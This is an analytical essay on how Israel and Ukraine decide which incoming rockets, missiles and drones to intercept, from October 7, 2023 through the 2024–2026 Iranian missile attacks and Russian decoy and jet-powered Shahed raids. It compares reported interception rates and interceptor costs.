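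Later accounts also mix up the figures. *Israel's Iron Dome system overwhelmed on October 7, inquiry reveals* (Tollast, 2025) gives 735 interceptions out of 800 threatening rockets for 2021, but the Israeli press had reported nearly the same numbers for 2014.

### October 7, 2023

The barrage that opened Hamas's attack on southern Israel was much bigger than any before it. An early analysis by the Modern War Institute at West Point put it at 2,200 to more than 3,000 rockets in 20 minutes. The army's later investigation found 1,400 in the first 20 minutes and 3,700 in four hours, according to JNS's *IDF report highlights failure of air-defense system on Oct. 7*, which drew on Israel's Channel 12. Even 1,400 in 20 minutes is 70 rockets a minute, compared with two a minute at Ashdod in 2019, although the October 7 rockets were spread over many more targets.

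JNS and Tollast both report that about half of the rockets got past the defenses, but this is probably a garbled version of a narrower finding. According to Israel National News's account of the air force's investigation, Hamas launched about 1,000 of the 3,700 rockets at the area along the Gaza border, and Iron Dome intercepted about 500 of those. The same article says that most of the fire went to the border area, and 1,000 is less than half of 3,700, so the 1,000 may include only rockets that threatened something. If it also includes rockets bound for fields, the batteries there stopped more than half of the threatening ones.

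Either way, the interception rate was far below the usual 85% to 90%. Israel had only a few batteries in the south that morning. Some failed in the first minutes and intercepted nothing, and others ran out of interceptors. Hamas fighters had cut the roads, and an officer and two soldiers died trying to resupply the batteries.

Moshe Patel, the head of Israel's missile defense organization, gave a very different account in CSIS's *Israel's Missile Defense Engagements Since October 7th* (2024), saying that the systems were fully deployed that day and had a very high success rate. The investigations came later, and they are more believable because they embarrassed the organizations that carried them out.

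Rockets killed 14 of the roughly 1,200 people who died on October 7, 2023. According to the JNS report, rocket deaths were low because the sirens gave people time to take shelter. But as Patel pointed out, people in shelters were less ready for the fighters coming through the fence, so the barrage helped Hamas even where it hit nothing.

To exploit the filter, Hamas would have needed rockets that did harm after the software had judged them harmless. An unguided rocket can't steer off its predicted path, and a crew that struggles to hit a city can't pick out a house missing from the software's map. In 2019 Hamas boasted about how many rockets it had fired at one target and did not mention the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter learns that stray rockets achieve nothing. A battery that shot at everything would suit the attacker better, because the strays would at least use up interceptors.

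Attackers can more easily exploit the other half of the rule, that Iron Dome does fire at anything bound for a town. Cheap rockets can use up an expensive battery's interceptors, and Hamas may well have counted on this. But saving interceptors would have meant letting those rockets hit the town, which would have helped only if something worse came later. If the batteries near Gaza could intercept only 500 of 1,000 threatening rockets, a better policy could have changed which 500 got through, perhaps protecting a crowded street instead of a warehouse, but not how many. It is unclear from public accounts whether the crews made such choices. The firing rules probably added little to the harm, and most of the threatening rockets that got through did so because the batteries were overloaded. The Modern War Institute reached much the same view within days, arguing that a defense that copes easily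 when 90 rockets in 100 miss will still fail once the attacker fires enough of them.

However, the number of rockets needed to overload Iron Dome depends on the batteries in place, and Israel had chosen how many to keep near Gaza on a quiet holiday morning. Tollast reports that Israeli planners had concentrated on Hezbollah, which had perhaps five times as many rockets as Hamas. Hamas could take advantage of that without knowing anything about the software. Ynetnews' *Flying blind* reports that the army's main lesson was to deploy more batteries even in long periods of calm, and that the air force wants bigger stocks and faster resupply. None of the published lessons involves changing the filter, although the army might not announce such a change.

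The filter works only if its map correctly marks the places to defend. Seven of the 14 people killed by rockets that day were in what JNS calls unprotected Bedouin communities. "Unprotected" may mean only that they had no shelters, as is true of many Bedouin villages in southern Israel. But if the map also showed their land as open ground, the software would have let those rockets fall even if it predicted their impact points correctly. Planners can also leave places undefended on purpose, as Israel did in 2024 when it let some Iranian ballistic missiles fall on its air bases.

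## Iranian missiles and Israel's choice of what to defend, 2024 to 2026

Iran first attacked Israel directly in April 2024, then again that October, in June 2025, and in a war from February 28 to April 8, 2026. Its main weapon was the ballistic missile, a large rocket that fires its engine for a few minutes, coasts through space and comes down more than 1,000 kilometers away.

Israel tries to stop these missiles in layers. Arrow-3 interceptors target them above the atmosphere, Arrow-2 and David's Sling interceptors target any that get through at lower altitudes, and Iron Dome is the last resort. American warships add a high-altitude interceptor called the SM-3, and in late 2024 the United States began sending Israel batteries of another, called THAAD. The best of these interceptors are also the scarcest, so Israel has to decide whether to shoot at a missile and, if so, which layer to use.

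### Counting interceptions in 2024

In the April 2024 attack, Iran fired more than 200 drones and 110 to 130 ballistic missiles, and Israel's army announced that the defenders had intercepted 99% of them. *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* (Fetter and Wright, 2025) gives a lower figure for the ballistic missiles alone. US officials had told ABC News that about half of the missiles failed at launch or in flight, so 50 to 70 threatened Israel. Press reports described nine or ten hits. If the defenders shot at every missile that arrived, they stopped 80% to 87%. The army's figure was higher because it included the drones, nearly all of which were shot down by aircraft, and probably also because it counted missiles that had broken down as interceptions.

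On October 1, Iran launched only ballistic missiles. Of about 200, some 180 survived the launch. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* checked that failure rate against Iranian videos. Neither Israel nor the United States published how many missiles the defenders had shot at or stopped.

Fetter and Wright estimated the interception rate from a video shot in Amman, Jordan, which shows the sky over most of Israel. They counted 45 to 55 missiles coming down over the Tel Aviv area. High-altitude interceptors had perhaps destroyed another five to ten before they came into view, so 50 to 65 missiles threatened the area. They also found reports of at least nine or ten impacts there, including three at the Tel Nof air base, one at a school, and several around the headquarters of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Ten hits from 50 missiles gives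 an interception rate of 80%, and nine from 65 gives 86%. The true rate could be lower, since some impacts may have gone unreported.

Fetter and Wright chose Tel Aviv to estimate the interception rate because the defenders would almost certainly have tried to stop every missile heading for it. A nationwide rate would have counted missiles that nobody shot at as interceptor failures. That could badly distort the result at Nevatim, an air base in the southern desert that took at least 32 hits. Fetter and Wright suspected that the defenders had engaged few of the missiles aimed at Nevatim and had saved their interceptors for the cities.

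### Thirty-two hits on Nevatim

Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* repeated the count with the same video and calculated an interception rate for Nevatim anyway. The rate was 65%, compared with 80% around Tel Aviv. Roughly half of the 165 missiles visible in the video were heading for Nevatim.

The 32 hits at Nevatim and an interception rate of 65% imply about 91 missiles, of which 59 were intercepted. If the defenders there succeeded in 80% of their attempts, as defenders did around Tel Aviv, those 59 interceptions took about 74 attempts. Nobody would then have tried to intercept the other 17 missiles. The numbers would be the same whether the crews chose not to engage those 17 or were unable to.

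There is a good case that Israel chose to let some of the missiles through. An air base is mostly open ground, and Israel had warning of the attack. *Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel 2025), a report for JINSA, a Washington group that promotes US-Israeli military cooperation, cites officials with knowledge of the attack who said that Israel evacuated several bases, concentrated its Arrow interceptors on key assets, especially radars, and allowed some missiles to land elsewhere. If so, the choice worked out well. One missile hit a hardened shelter for F-35 fighters, but the attack damaged no aircraft at Nevatim.

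That detail comes from the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts*, which nevertheless argues that Iran overloaded the base's defenses. Only four missiles had reached Nevatim in April. In October, Iran left out the slow drones and cruise missiles that had given Israel hours to prepare, used more reliable missiles, and fired most of them at one base in quick succession so that the crews had no time to reload. The Washington Institute's *Israel's Missile Defense Performance* also doubts that crews could have made fine distinctions during such an intense barrage.

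The two explanations are compatible. As Arms Control Wonk points out, a decision to defend the base less heavily would suggest that the defenses were overloaded. A commander with interceptors to spare has no reason to let missiles fall among parked fighters, but one who is short of them has to leave something less protected, and an evacuated base is a better choice than a suburb. Planners call this preferential defense. Overload probably explains why dozens of missiles got through in October, and Israel's priorities help explain why most of them landed at Nevatim.

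It is less certain how far the crews followed those priorities during the attack. The best public source for the claim that Israel deliberately let missiles land is a group of officials who also gave a count that looks wrong. They said about 100 missiles struck Israeli bases, roughly twice as many as outside analysts found in the whole country. If 100 of 180 missiles hit bases, the defenders stopped at most 44%. Either the satellite images and videos missed dozens of craters, or the officials were counting something else, such as debris.

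The Washington Institute wanted Israel to announce when it had chosen to let missiles through, because the Gulf states had watched videos of Iranian missiles landing in Israel and might lose confidence in missile defense. But Iran would also learn from any such announcement which targets Israel was willing to leave undefended.

### June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025. Iran responded by launching 574 missiles over 12 days, of which 532 threatened Israeli territory, according to figures that Cicurel compiled partly from Israeli officials. The defenders tried to intercept 322 and stopped 273, or 85%. Binnie reported in *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted* that Israel's defense ministry put the rate at 86%.

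The defenders therefore did not engage about 210 of the 532 missiles. Cicurel thinks most of these failed in flight or landed in open areas. Israel was apparently applying something like Iron Dome's impact-point filter to ballistic missiles, although it was unclear whether the crews could do this at Nevatim the year before.

Iran began with large barrages aimed mainly at military sites. Within days it shifted toward cities and infrastructure, and from June 18 it fired smaller salvos more often. It had little choice about their size because Israeli aircraft were destroying its launchers. The later salvos had higher hit rates, which Cicurel attributes partly to heavier and more accurate missiles.

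After October, Iran turned from air bases, where missiles had got through, to places that Israel could not evacuate and had to defend. If Iran had been trying to exploit how Israel chose what to defend in October, it would have kept firing at the bases. The change did more harm to civilians and made Israel use more interceptors per missile fired.

The Jordanian photographer kept posting videos, which let anyone count some of the interceptors fired. From six of the videos, Arms Control Wonk counted at least 34 Arrow-3 interceptors, about nine Arrow-2s and 39 THAADs. The true totals were certainly higher, since the videos missed many of the attacks. Iranian propaganda films had already used the October 2024 video, so Iran's missile forces could have made the same count.

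On June 19, Iran fired a missile with a cluster warhead, which opened about seven kilometers up and released some 20 small bombs, according to an Israeli statement reported in TWZ's *Iran Just Used Ballistic Missiles With Cluster Warheads To Strike Israel*. Amnesty International's *Iranian forces’ use of cluster munitions in ‘12 Day War’* (2025) condemned the use of these weapons as unlawful. Cicurel's *The Eroding Shield* (2026) lists three known uses in that war. In the next war, about half of Iran's missiles carried cluster warheads.

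### How a cluster warhead defeats impact prediction

An ordinary Iranian warhead holds about half a ton or more of explosive. A cluster warhead typically carries about 24 bomblets, each with 2 to 5 kilograms of explosive, and opens 7 to 10 kilometers above the ground, according to an Israeli military official cited in *Iranian cluster missiles pose extra challenge for Israel's air defences* (Scheer, 2026). The bomblets then fall unguided over a wide area. *How Iran’s use of cluster munitions is challenging Israel’s air defenses* (Diamond, Mezzofiore and Saifi) maps two attacks in which they landed across seven miles and eight miles, respectively.

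Before the warhead opens, the software tracks one object and predicts one landing area. Afterwards, it must track about two dozen bomblets and predict where each will land, in much less time. The filter can still help by ignoring bomblets headed for open fields, as it does with stray rockets from Gaza. But if a third of the ground below is built up, eight of 24 bomblets would be heading for buildings, and stopping them would take at least eight Iron Dome interceptors, whereas one Arrow-3 might have destroyed the whole warhead in space.

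Experts disagree about whether firing at bomblets is worthwhile. Yehoshua Kalisky, a researcher at Tel Aviv University, told Scheer that nobody can intercept them after release. Tal Inbar, a missile expert who consults for Israeli defense companies, told Diamond and colleagues that Iron Dome can intercept them but sometimes fails. A former head of Israel's air defenses said that stopping a few was better than stopping none.

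The defenders would like to save their Arrow-3s for cluster missiles and let the lower layers handle the rest, but Israeli officials told Ynet that nobody can determine in flight whether a missile carries bomblets or a single large charge. Even a successful interception in space may leave some bomblets to fall. *Iran Is Piercing Israel's Ballistic Missile Defenses* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) explains that releasing the bomblets early bypasses the lower layers and puts more pressure on the small stock of high-altitude interceptors. Israel can either keep using those interceptors or accept scattered damage.

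Scattered damage is easier to accept when people are in shelters. A bomblet explodes much like a grenade and is unlikely to penetrate a reinforced room. By March 19, 2026, Iran had fired more than 350 missiles, about half with cluster warheads, and officials attributed at least nine deaths to the bomblets. On March 1, a single large warhead killed nine people in the town of Beit Shemesh, where it collapsed the roof of a shelter.

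### Dimona, Arad and the cheaper interceptors

The air force did not fire an Arrow at the Beit Shemesh missile. Several interceptors from another system missed it, and senior officials told Ynet (2026) that an Arrow would have had a much better chance of hitting it. An army official said there was no policy to limit the use of interceptors. The attack came on only the second day of the war, so a shortage is not an obvious explanation.

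On March 21, two missiles with large conventional warheads hit the southern cities of Dimona and Arad, injuring nearly 200 people. David's Sling tried to intercept them and failed. Rafael had designed the system mainly for heavy rockets and cruise missiles, but had recently upgraded it to handle some of the missiles that Arrow-3 would otherwise have to intercept.

Ynet's *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad* reports that air defense crews choose which system to use under a policy that the air force commander sets and that depends partly on how many interceptors are left and which batteries are available. The article puts the price of an interceptor at about $320,000 for David's Sling and $650,000 for Arrow-3, while Fetter and Wright give $1 million for David's Sling and $2 million to $4 million for Arrow-3. Officials said that money was not necessarily the reason for using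 David's Sling, and pointed to interceptor stocks.

The air force denied that the failures were systemic, noting that David's Sling had stopped missiles of the same family before. Other security officials complained that the policy of extending its use to ballistic missiles ignored the damage from low-altitude interceptions, which scatter debris and bomblets over towns. By the end of that week, Israel was limiting its use of its best interceptors and relying more on David's Sling and even Iron Dome, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Jerusalem Post (2026). The Times of Israel's *IDF indicates that it’s not running ‘critically low’ on missile interceptors* describes how the army had rejected a report earlier in March that it was running critically low on interceptors. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that, under a plan agreed before the war, American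 high-end interceptors would take most of the ballistic missiles aimed at Israel, drawing down US stocks.

Two failures on one night are not enough to show that the policy was wrong. Suppose an Arrow stops nine missiles in ten, a David's Sling stops seven in ten, and each missile that gets through does 10 units of harm. Firing the Arrow instead of the David's Sling prevents two more units of harm on average. But the Arrow would prevent nine if it were kept for a later night when no other interceptor was available. The commander should hold it back if the chance of such a night is greater than two in nine, or about 22%.

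In early April, after five weeks of war, the Israeli army estimated that Iran still had about 1,000 missiles that could reach Israel. That was more than Iran fired in the whole war, so it was reasonable for Israel to keep some Arrow interceptors in reserve. The fighting stopped on April 8, and Israel does not disclose how many Arrows it had left, so outsiders can't judge whether it saved too many.

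### What the 92% covers

The day after the strikes on Dimona and Arad, the air force announced that Iran had fired about 440 missiles at Israel and that the defenders had intercepted 92% of them. A few days earlier, the army was still withholding both figures, unlike in June 2025.

Lappin's *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles* reports that an army spokesman gave the same 92% interception rate and counted only four direct hits, in Tel Aviv, Beit Shemesh, Arad and Dimona. But 8% of 440 missiles is about 35, so about 31 others were not intercepted and did not count as direct hits. Most of them were probably cluster missiles. An analyst told The New Arab that, by March 27, the army's statements indicated nine hits by single warheads and 30 cases of cluster warheads (*How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?*, 2026).

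Those 39 missiles are about 9% of the roughly 450 that Iran fired at Israel in the first four weeks (Armstrong, 2026, *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war*). The air force therefore seems to have divided by all the missiles fired, including any that broke up on the way or fell in the desert. The 85% for June 2025 covered only missiles that the defenders tried to stop. The newer method would give a rate of 91% for June, based on 49 damaging hits out of 574 missiles, so most of the apparent improvement between the two wars comes from the change in method.

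| Round | Ballistic missiles fired at Israel | Interception rate | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 110–130 | 80–87% (Fetter and Wright) | Missiles that threatened Israel |
| October 2024 | About 200 | 80–86% (Fetter and Wright) | Missiles bound for the Tel Aviv area |
| June 2025 | 574 | 85% (Cicurel) | Missiles the defenders tried to stop |
| February–April 2026 | About 650 | 92% (air force, to March 22) | Apparently all missiles fired |

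The average also hides a sharp rise in the hit rate during the war. By Cicurel's count, 3% of the missiles fired at Israel in the first two weeks hit populated areas, but about 27% did from March 13 to 22. The first days count most in the average because Iran fired most heavily then, when few missiles got through. Cicurel attributes the rise largely to cluster warheads. A missile that scatters a few bomblets over a suburb counts as a hit, just as the one in Beit Shemesh does, so the harm rose much less than the hit rate.

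Over the whole war, Iran's missiles killed 20 people in Israel and four Palestinians in the West Bank, and injured about 7,000, according to The New Arab. In June 2025, slightly fewer missiles killed at least 31 people.

### Did Israel stop shooting at cluster munitions?

On March 30, Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that the Israeli military had reportedly said that, to save interceptors, it did not try to intercept cluster munitions. If that were true of the missiles carrying them, Iran could have got a missile past the defenses just by changing its warhead.

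The army's own statements describe a narrower practice. Scheer reported that on March 18 a spokesman told reporters the military was doing all it could to intercept cluster missiles as "high up as possible". The next day, according to The Yeshiva World's *WHICH TO SHOOT DOWN?*, officials said that the air force sometimes let individual bomblets fall after a warhead had opened, particularly when people were in shelters, to save short-range interceptors such as Iron Dome's. The Times of Israel's *Iran’s cluster missiles scatter bombs and destruction across Israel* (2026) adds that the defenses had intercepted many cluster missiles, which made it hard to know how many Iran had fired.

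"Cluster munition" can mean the missile or the bomblets it releases, and Human Rights Watch probably repeated a statement about bomblets in words that seem to cover both. Crews couldn't identify a cluster missile before it opened, so they could not have followed a policy of ignoring cluster missiles without also ignoring missiles that carried half a ton of explosive.

Human Rights Watch also reviewed 30 videos of falling bomblets and saw no sign of interception. This is weak evidence, because a missile that an Arrow destroys in space usually leaves no falling bomblets to film. Missiles can also go unintercepted for reasons other than a decision not to intercept them. FDD's Long War Journal (2026) notes that in one case an air force inquiry found that the defenses had not intercepted a missile because it broke up in the air.

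### What Iran could have learned

From March 19, Iran could read in the Israeli press that Israel would not try to intercept some bomblets. It could have guessed this earlier from videos of the sky over Tel Aviv. Cicurel writes that Iran has "every incentive" to treat Israeli rationing as proof that its tactics work, and to use them more, but he offers no evidence that Iran acted on that incentive.

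The timing suggests that the officials' statement did not change Iran's choice of warheads. About a week before the statement, Diamond and colleagues reported, citing an Israeli official, that about half of Iran's missiles carried cluster warheads. The army's figure was still about half at the end of the war. Such a rough figure could hide a modest increase, and on March 19 officials already thought the share was rising, but there was no obvious jump after the statement.

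Iran used cluster warheads occasionally in June 2025. At some point between then and the first days of the 2026 war, it must have decided to use them more often. By that time it had seen that the bomblets reached the ground, and Israel had announced how high the warhead opened and how many bomblets it released. The basic design is older. In 2023, similar bomblets fell on the Iranian city of Gorgan after what Human Rights Watch describes as an apparent failed missile test. Iran had not yet fired a missile at Israel from its own territory, so the designers can't have been responding to how Israel rationed its interceptors in these wars.

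Iran may still have taken missile defenses into account. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs a firm that studies munitions, thinks it probably chose to release the bomblets at high altitude partly to make interception harder. He also thinks the weapon is better suited to terrorizing civilians than to any military purpose, because it scatters so few bomblets over so large an area. Inbar calls it a way to bypass missile defenses, but adds that Iran could no longer organize large barrages and needed to do widespread damage with a few missiles. Another possible aim was to make Israel use up its interceptors.

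The results fit an aim of disruption or attrition better than an aim of killing as many people as possible. Iran fired roughly equal numbers of the two types, and by March 27 cluster missiles had got through about three times as often, yet they accounted for only nine of the 24 deaths in Cicurel's count. They also sent millions of people to shelters and caused damage in many places at once.

The cluster warhead mainly exploited the limits of Israel's interceptors and the size of its stocks, rather than its decision to leave some bomblets alone. If Israel had fired at every bomblet, each missile could have used up many interceptors that Israel also needed against Hezbollah's rockets. If it had fired an Arrow-3 at every missile, it would have run short of those sooner. Overload therefore caused most of the extra damage, unless Israel held back more Arrows than it needed to.

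Iran has not explained its choice. Amnesty International wrote to the Iranian authorities about cluster munitions in July 2025, and CNN and Human Rights Watch asked about them in March 2026. None had received an answer when they published.

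## Russian decoy drones and Ukraine's choice of interceptor

Iran used up Israel's interceptors with lethal missiles, and Russia gets some of the same effect over Ukraine with decoy drones that often carry no explosives. It flies them among its Shaheds, propeller-driven attack drones of Iranian design that Russian factories now build by the thousand. These decoys mainly make Ukraine use up interceptors and its crews' time, while the decoys over Lebanon and Iraq mainly got radars to switch on.

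### Gerberas and Parodiyas

Russia's main decoys are the Gerbera and the Parodiya ("parody"). Ukraine's Air Force had no name for them when they began to appear in numbers in autumn 2024. *Russians increasingly deploy unidentified drones alongside Shaheds, Air Force reports* (Romanenko, 2024) describes a night in October when crews shot down three Shaheds and the Air Force counted ten other drones separately. In November 2024, the Associated Press' *Operation False Target* traced the decoys to a plant in the Alabuga industrial zone in central Russia. ABC News' *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys* reports that they were made of foam and meant to make Ukraine waste scarce resources, including expensive missiles.

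A Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed $50,000 to $70,000, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026). Russia could therefore build about 25 Gerberas for the price of one Shahed, but it has sent far fewer than that per Shahed. In February 2025, Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said that about half the Russian drones were decoys (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*).

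Since September 8, 2025, Ukraine has published approximate counts of the attack drones in each raid. Anokhin (2026) totaled these counts by month in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. Decoys made up 42% of launches in September and October, 38% in November and 40% in December. Their share had fallen to 34% by April 2026, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026). Russia launched about 2,200 decoys in each of October 2025 and April 2026, so the share fell only because it launched more Shaheds.

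Anokhin's figures for January to August 2025 are only estimates, because he assumed that 59% of the drones were attack drones in every month, although Ihnat had put the share at half in February. The share of decoys also varied widely between raids, which the monthly averages don't show. On the night of December 5–6, 2025, 54% of the 653 drones were decoys, whereas in some small raids only about 20% were.

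Some decoys now carry warheads. In October 2025, Ihnat warned that Gerberas and other decoys could carry explosives, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. Censor.NET's *Russian decoy drones have long been equipped with explosives* quotes him as saying that Ukrainians had repeatedly found cameras and several kilograms of explosives in them. Such a charge is small compared with a Shahed's but large enough to kill someone.

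Russia has also disguised some of its real weapons as more dangerous ones. By December 2025, it had begun arming Shaheds with air-to-air missiles (Snake Island Institute, *Defense Tech Monthly*, December 2025). In 2026, it fitted other Shaheds with mock missiles to attract interceptors.

### When a drone is worth an interceptor

Crews can't tell a decoy from a Shahed right away, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Air Force warns of threat from decoy drones*. They can do it later by sound or sight. Until then, a crew has to decide whether an unidentified drone is worth an interceptor. It should fire if

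**chance the drone is armed × chance of a kill × damage prevented > cost of the interceptor**

If an armed drone would do $1 million of damage and an interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping it, firing at a drone that is certainly armed prevents $800,000 of damage on average. A $500,000 missile is therefore worth firing only if the drone has more than a 62.5% chance of being armed. For a $2,000 interceptor drone, which crews fly at the target, the threshold is 0.25%.

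In autumn 2025, about 60% of the drones were attack drones, so a crew that knew only this average and had only the $500,000 missile should have held fire. In April 2026, the share was 66%, and the same crew should have fired. The threshold falls between these two shares by coincidence, since the damage figure is invented, but a moderate share of decoys can make an expensive missile not worth firing.

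In a hypothetical raid, Russia sends 60 Shaheds and 40 unarmed decoys that nobody can tell apart. If Ukraine has only missiles, firing one at every drone costs $50 million, and the 12 Shaheds that still get through do $12 million in damage, for a total loss of $62 million. Holding fire would result in $60 million in damage. Without the decoys, Ukraine would fire 60 missiles and lose $42 million in all. The decoys therefore add at least $18 million to Ukraine's losses, or $450,000 per decoy.

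If Ukraine uses $2,000 interceptor drones, firing at all 100 targets costs $200,000, and each decoy adds only $2,000 to Ukraine's losses. A Gerbera costs about that much to build, so cheap interceptors remove nearly all of the decoy's advantage.

Interceptor drones make it safer for Ukraine to be predictable. Russia could send only decoys if it knew that crews always fired a missile, or only Shaheds if it knew that they always held fire. Crews with enough interceptor drones can chase every target, even if Russia knows they will. A raid of 100 decoys would then cost Ukraine about $200,000, and Russia would have spent at least that much building them.

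Real interceptor drones are a little worse than the one in the example. United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, gives a price of $3,000 to $5,000 and an average success rate of 68%. With these figures, the threshold is still below 1%. If crews keep trying until they hit, shooting down a Gerbera uses $4,400 to $7,400 of interceptors on average. Ukraine still spends more on each Gerbera than Russia does, but the difference is thousands of dollars rather than hundreds of thousands.

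The interceptor's price also leaves out the crew's time. A crew chasing a Gerbera can't chase a Shahed, so in a large raid decoys can still help Shaheds get through, however cheap the interceptors are.

Crews used to save some of that time by letting a drone go when they were sure it was an unarmed decoy. *Ukrainian troops identify Shahed and fake drones by sound* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2025) reports that by May 2025 they had learned to recognize decoys by their sound, appearance and flight, although this took experience. Letting decoys go is riskier now that some Gerberas carry explosives, but the risk still doesn't justify an expensive missile, because if a Gerbera would do $50,000 of damage, firing at it saves $40,000 at most.

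The mock air-to-air missile exploits a different part of the calculation by making a Shahed, which is armed anyway, look more valuable to stop because it seems able to shoot down an aircraft. The trick works only if the defender sends a better interceptor, or more of them, than it would against an ordinary Shahed.

### How Ukraine divided the work

According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026), Pavlo Yelizarov, the Air Force's deputy commander, listed mobile fire groups, interceptor drones and short-range missiles as weapons Ukraine uses against Shaheds. Fire groups are small teams that drive to where they expect Shaheds and mostly use machine guns. Ukraine also jams the Shaheds' navigation. It needs its Patriot interceptors, which are in short supply, for ballistic missiles.

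This division makes sense even when a drone is certainly armed. If an interceptor drone stops 68% of Shaheds and a missile stops 80%, using the missile prevents another $120,000 of damage on average, less than a quarter of the missile's price. The missile should go to a target that the cheaper weapon would probably miss. Yelizarov called interceptor drones cost-effective but said he relied more on short-range missiles.

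Of more than 300 interceptor crews under the Air Force's command, 66 had shot down more than ten Shaheds in a year and 170 had shot down none, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s Air Force reports efficiency problems*. Yelizarov blamed how the Air Force was using its resources rather than a lack of them. Using a $3,000 interceptor saves no money if the pilot is badly trained or no drones come within range.

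Interceptor drones accounted for about a third of the drones that Ukraine shot down by February 2026, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026). *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that crews flew nearly 55% more interceptor sorties in March than in February.

Ukraine's overall interception rate rose over the same months. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation's figures come from a monthly newsletter by data analyst Marcus Welsch. Other issues include Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI* and Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*. The table adds figures from Kossov's *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026), the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026), and Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026).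 The last is by an anonymous analyst who adds up the Air Force's daily reports.

| Month | Drones stopped | Jet-powered drones stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 87% | – | Kyiv Dialogue |
| October 2025 | 80% | – | Kyiv Dialogue |
| November 2025 | 84% | – | Kyiv Dialogue |
| December 2025 | 80% | – | Kossov |
| January 2026 | 83% | – | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| February 2026 | 87% | – | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
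| March 2026 | 90% | – | Kossov |
| April 2026 | 89% | – | Welsch |
| May 2026 | 91.5% | – | Welsch |
| October 2026 | 75% (apparently without decoys) | 66% | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| November 2026 | 82% (night raids) | 73% | Owl Insight |

The rise to May is impressive because Russia was sending more drones. It launched a record 7,503 in May, and 634 got past the defenses, compared with 1,077 in October 2025. Welsch credits better coordination as well as interceptor drones, and nobody has published figures that would separate their effects.

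### Russia's jets

Russia had already tried several ways to get past Ukraine's defenses, including larger raids and video links that let operators steer some Shaheds in flight. The most effective was fitting Shaheds with jet engines, which make them fly faster and higher than the propeller type. This gives crews less time to react and puts many of the drones out of reach of the cheap interceptors. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered Shaheds in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, by Harasym and colleagues' count. They blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to foresee the change.

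The effect was already visible in July, when the total weight of explosives that got through was more than double June's, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's monitor. Russian attacks killed at least 377 civilians that month. In August, jets made up as many as two-thirds of the drones in some raids, although propeller Shaheds still outnumbered them overall, as Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*.

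Expensive missiles become worth firing again when the target is a jet. If an interceptor drone has only a 10% chance of stopping a jet, it is still worth launching at $2,000, but it will usually fail. A missile with an 80% chance would prevent $700,000 more damage on average than the drone would, which is more than the missile's $500,000 price. A defender with enough missiles should therefore fire them at jets, but Ukraine doesn't have enough.

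Ukraine has made up part of the shortfall with aircraft. *Достигает 80%* (Babich, 2026), a report on a statement by Ukraine's General Staff, lists F-16, Mirage and MiG-29 fighters, along with anti-aircraft guns, shoulder-fired missiles and newer interceptor drones. The General Staff said that Ukraine had stopped nearly 60% of Russia's jet-powered drones over the previous three months. On September 30, the Air Force reported a record 84%, according to *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026).

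Ukraine's interception rate for jet drones has continued to improve. In one week in late November, Ukraine stopped 77% of the jets and 91% of the other drones, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia’s jet Shaheds in a week* (2026). But 255 of the roughly 325 drones that got through were jets. The following week, jets made up more than two-thirds of all launches, and Ukraine stopped about 82% of the total, according to Charter 97's *Генштаб ВСУ раскрыл, какой процент российских дронов обезврежен за неделю* (2026).

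Vivdych (2026) reports in *Fewer targets, more waves* that the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, thinks Russia can also save some of its missiles for concentrated strikes because the jets get through more reliably.

Russia could benefit from jet-powered drones without knowing Ukraine's engagement policy. It only needed to know that Ukraine relied heavily on slow, cheap interceptors, a fact Ukrainian officials had proudly publicized. Choosing targets less predictably would not have made those interceptors faster. Overload therefore probably caused most of the extra leakage since June, although better preparation might have reduced it.

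### What the Ukrainian counts leave out

Ukraine publishes far more about its air defense than most countries at war, but its figures are least reliable on decoys. In 2024 the Air Force listed many drones as "lost", meaning they had vanished from radar. They might have run out of fuel or been jammed, according to 112.ua's *Ignat reported what Russia uses during attacks on Ukraine, besides 'Shahed'*. On October 2, 2024, Ukraine shot down 78 of 105 drones and listed 23 as lost. Over the next two months, the lost share rose to 45%, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* (2024).

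A decoy that flew until it ran out of fuel, as Russia intended, could fall into the same category as a Shahed that Ukrainian jamming had sent into a field. The General Staff's weekly totals now combine drones that Ukraine destroyed with those it "suppressed", so readers can't tell how many disappeared.

The split between decoys and attack drones is also approximate. Anokhin lists 300, 300 and 400 attack drones for three of the largest raids of December 2025, and such round numbers are almost certainly estimates. Crews may identify some drones by sound, and searchers may find wreckage, but a drone that vanished from radar at night over open country may have been neither heard nor found.

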